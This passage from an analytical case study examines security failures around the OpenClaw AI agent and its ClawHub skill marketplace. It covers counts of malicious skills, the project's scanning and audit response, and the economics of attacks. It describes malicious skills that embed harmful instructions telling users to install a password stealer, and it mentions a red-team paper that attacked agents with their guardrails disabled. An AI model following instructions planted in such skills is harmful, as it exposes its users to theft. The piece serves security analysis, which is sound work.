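| OpenSourceMalware | January 27 to February 2 | 386 | Skills tied to the same attack server |
| Koi | Early February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Koi | Up to February 16 | 824 | Continued scans as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills |
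| Hackread (Bitdefender) | February | 17% | Skills that Bitdefender analyzed |

Koi's figures are the most useful because they are measured against a clear total. The malicious share fell from about 12% in early February to just under 8% two weeks later, even though the malicious count more than doubled.

Counting skills also exaggerates the number of attackers. One account uploaded 354 of the 386 malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware reported, including dozens of near-identical copies. A limit of ten skills per account would have cut the total to 36, though the attacker could have opened more accounts. That one account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but downloading a skill wasn't enough for a theft, since the user still had to follow the instructions and install the second program.

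OpenSourceMalware's post, updated on February 2 and 3, is the earliest report of how Steinberger answered warnings about these skills. The group's researchers had contacted him and ClawHub's administrators several times by email and on social media before he replied to a tweet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, the researcher Paul McCarty said Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to address the issue. This is McCarty's account, but it fits ThaiCERT's report that the developers admitted they couldn't review the submissions in time. Most of the malicious skills were still online.

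The project changed course within a week. On February 7, Steinberger announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, according to OneClickClaw's *Managed AI Hosting Just Got a Security Upgrade* (2026). One of the signers was O'Reilly, who had revealed the open control panels and was now the project's security adviser.

Scanning probably helped a lot. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills that had got past it between February and May, and ClawHub then removed them. Scanning also created more work. Of the more than 700 moderation issues ClawHub's team closed in about a month that spring, around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

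### How fame changed the risk

In November 2025, almost all the risk fell on the person who wrote the code. Suppose a hobby project has ten users, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $2,000 because of a flaw. The expected loss is $200 a year, too little to justify a $5,000 audit. With 100,000 users, the same flaw causes an expected loss of $2 million a year.

The 1% would also rise as the project grew, because more users attract more attackers. Koi identified the password-stealing program for Mac computers as one that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Suppose an attacker pays $1,000 for a month and, to use invented figures for the rest, one user in 500 falls for the trick and each victim yields $300. With ten users, the attacker can expect to take in $6. The attack breaks even at about 1,700 users and brings in $60,000 at 100,000. A project can therefore be safe for months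 because it has too few users to be worth attacking, and its author may easily mistake that for evidence that the code is secure.

OpenClaw attracted users and attackers faster than it got help. The first known malicious skills appeared on ClawHub on January 27, and its scanning partnership followed 11 days later, which is fast for a volunteer project but left time for hundreds of uploads. Steinberger had been handling releases alone, and by about May one other person was sharing the work. The foundation's full-time team came roughly half a year after the surge, and a full professional audit came after that. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 flaws, two rated high and none critical, and that developers had repaired everything that needed action. The audit was part of an OpenAI program.

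The new users also knew less about security than the early ones. The foundation announced, with some pride, that many had never written a line of code. ThaiCERT advised users to run their own security checks before installing a skill, but many of the new users probably didn't know how.

### Whether money or rivals explain it

Steinberger gained a great deal from releasing early, although he sold nothing. Strangers tried the agent, hundreds of them contributed code, investors approached him, and a leading AI company hired him within weeks of the worst security reports. Users suffered the thefts, and none of the published counts includes a total for their losses. For him, the failures mostly meant lost time and irritation. His incentives therefore fit the earlier account of a builder who bears a small share of the harm, even though he had no revenue to protect and didn't have to worry about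 running out of money.

Lack of money explains little of why OpenClaw was released before testing. In November, its developer had hardly anything to test except a way to relay WhatsApp messages. By February, he was turning investors away and could surely have found the few thousand pounds that several days of professional red-teaming cost. But the agent already had its audience by then, and the surge had taken only about a week, which was too short to hire and brief an outside firm and have it finish the work.

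Standard code scanners would have caught some of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran two of them on 217 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, and one detected 21.7% and the other 13.8%. With rules written for agents, the same scanners detected 66.8% and 75.1%, but the researchers derived those rules from 229 earlier OpenClaw flaws, so nobody could have used them before release. AISLE, which sells AI security analysis, says its system found 15 of the first 73 published flaws. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* argues that any security review in the first week would have flagged the missing basic controls. The types of flaw in the advisories make this plausible, although it is easier to say in hindsight.

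A small amount of work would have improved security the most at ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within a few minutes, and many of the malicious skills had the harmful instruction in plain text in the opening paragraph. A simple automatic check and an upload limit might have taken a day or two to write. In late January, Steinberger didn't have that time, or a second person he trusted to do the work.

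OpenClaw still sometimes put convenience ahead of security after it had staff, donors and large partners. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, included a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the project tightened restrictions, and Steinberger called balancing convenience against safe defaults a hard game. O'Reilly had told 404 Media in January that better design can reduce the danger, but that there will always be some tradeoff between what an agent can do and how risky it is.

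Rivals had almost nothing to do with the first release. Steinberger built the tool because it annoyed him that it didn't exist. Competitors appeared only after the surge, and at least one advertised security. The founder of AI.com promised an easy, hardened version of OpenClaw, although Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name. In March, Steinberger complained that Tencent had copied ClawHub's skills into its own directory without supporting the project, according to MyClaw's *OpenClaw's Peter Steinberger Calls Out Tencent for Mirroring ClawHub Without Permission*. By about May, Tencent was supplying full-time maintainers.

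Competition for attention is harder to rule out. OpenClaw was released first, and most of the security work came after it had users. Such competition would produce that order, but a hobbyist with no competitors would probably have done the same.

### Reasons to discount the record

Steinberger argues that the number of advisories mostly reflects OpenClaw's fame, because a published flaw in it is "a career trophy". He has a good point, since OpenSSL's count of known flaws also jumped after Heartbleed led more people to look for them. Still, fame can't explain away the 535 reports that his own project accepted and published.

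He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, with alarming results. He writes that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access. *Agents of Chaos* now acknowledges that the guardrails were disabled. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, so some of the reported failures come from letting strangers share an agent. That defense is less convincing for malicious skills, because they reached people who were using the agent as intended.

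Another reason open projects look worse than closed ones is that they publish flaws a company might fix silently. According to its documentation, OpenClaw does keep flaws in the ClawHub service itself private by default, unless they have affected users or users need to act. But its code and most of its mistakes are public, and by March 2026 its tests covered more of its harness than several better-funded agents' tests covered of theirs.

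The most serious limit of this example is that OpenClaw was included because it became famous. It can show how quickly a hobby project's risks can grow, but not how often that happens. Most weekend projects never attract many users or any thieves. Afsar's random sample of MCP servers, many of which didn't start, is a better guide to how such projects usually turn out.
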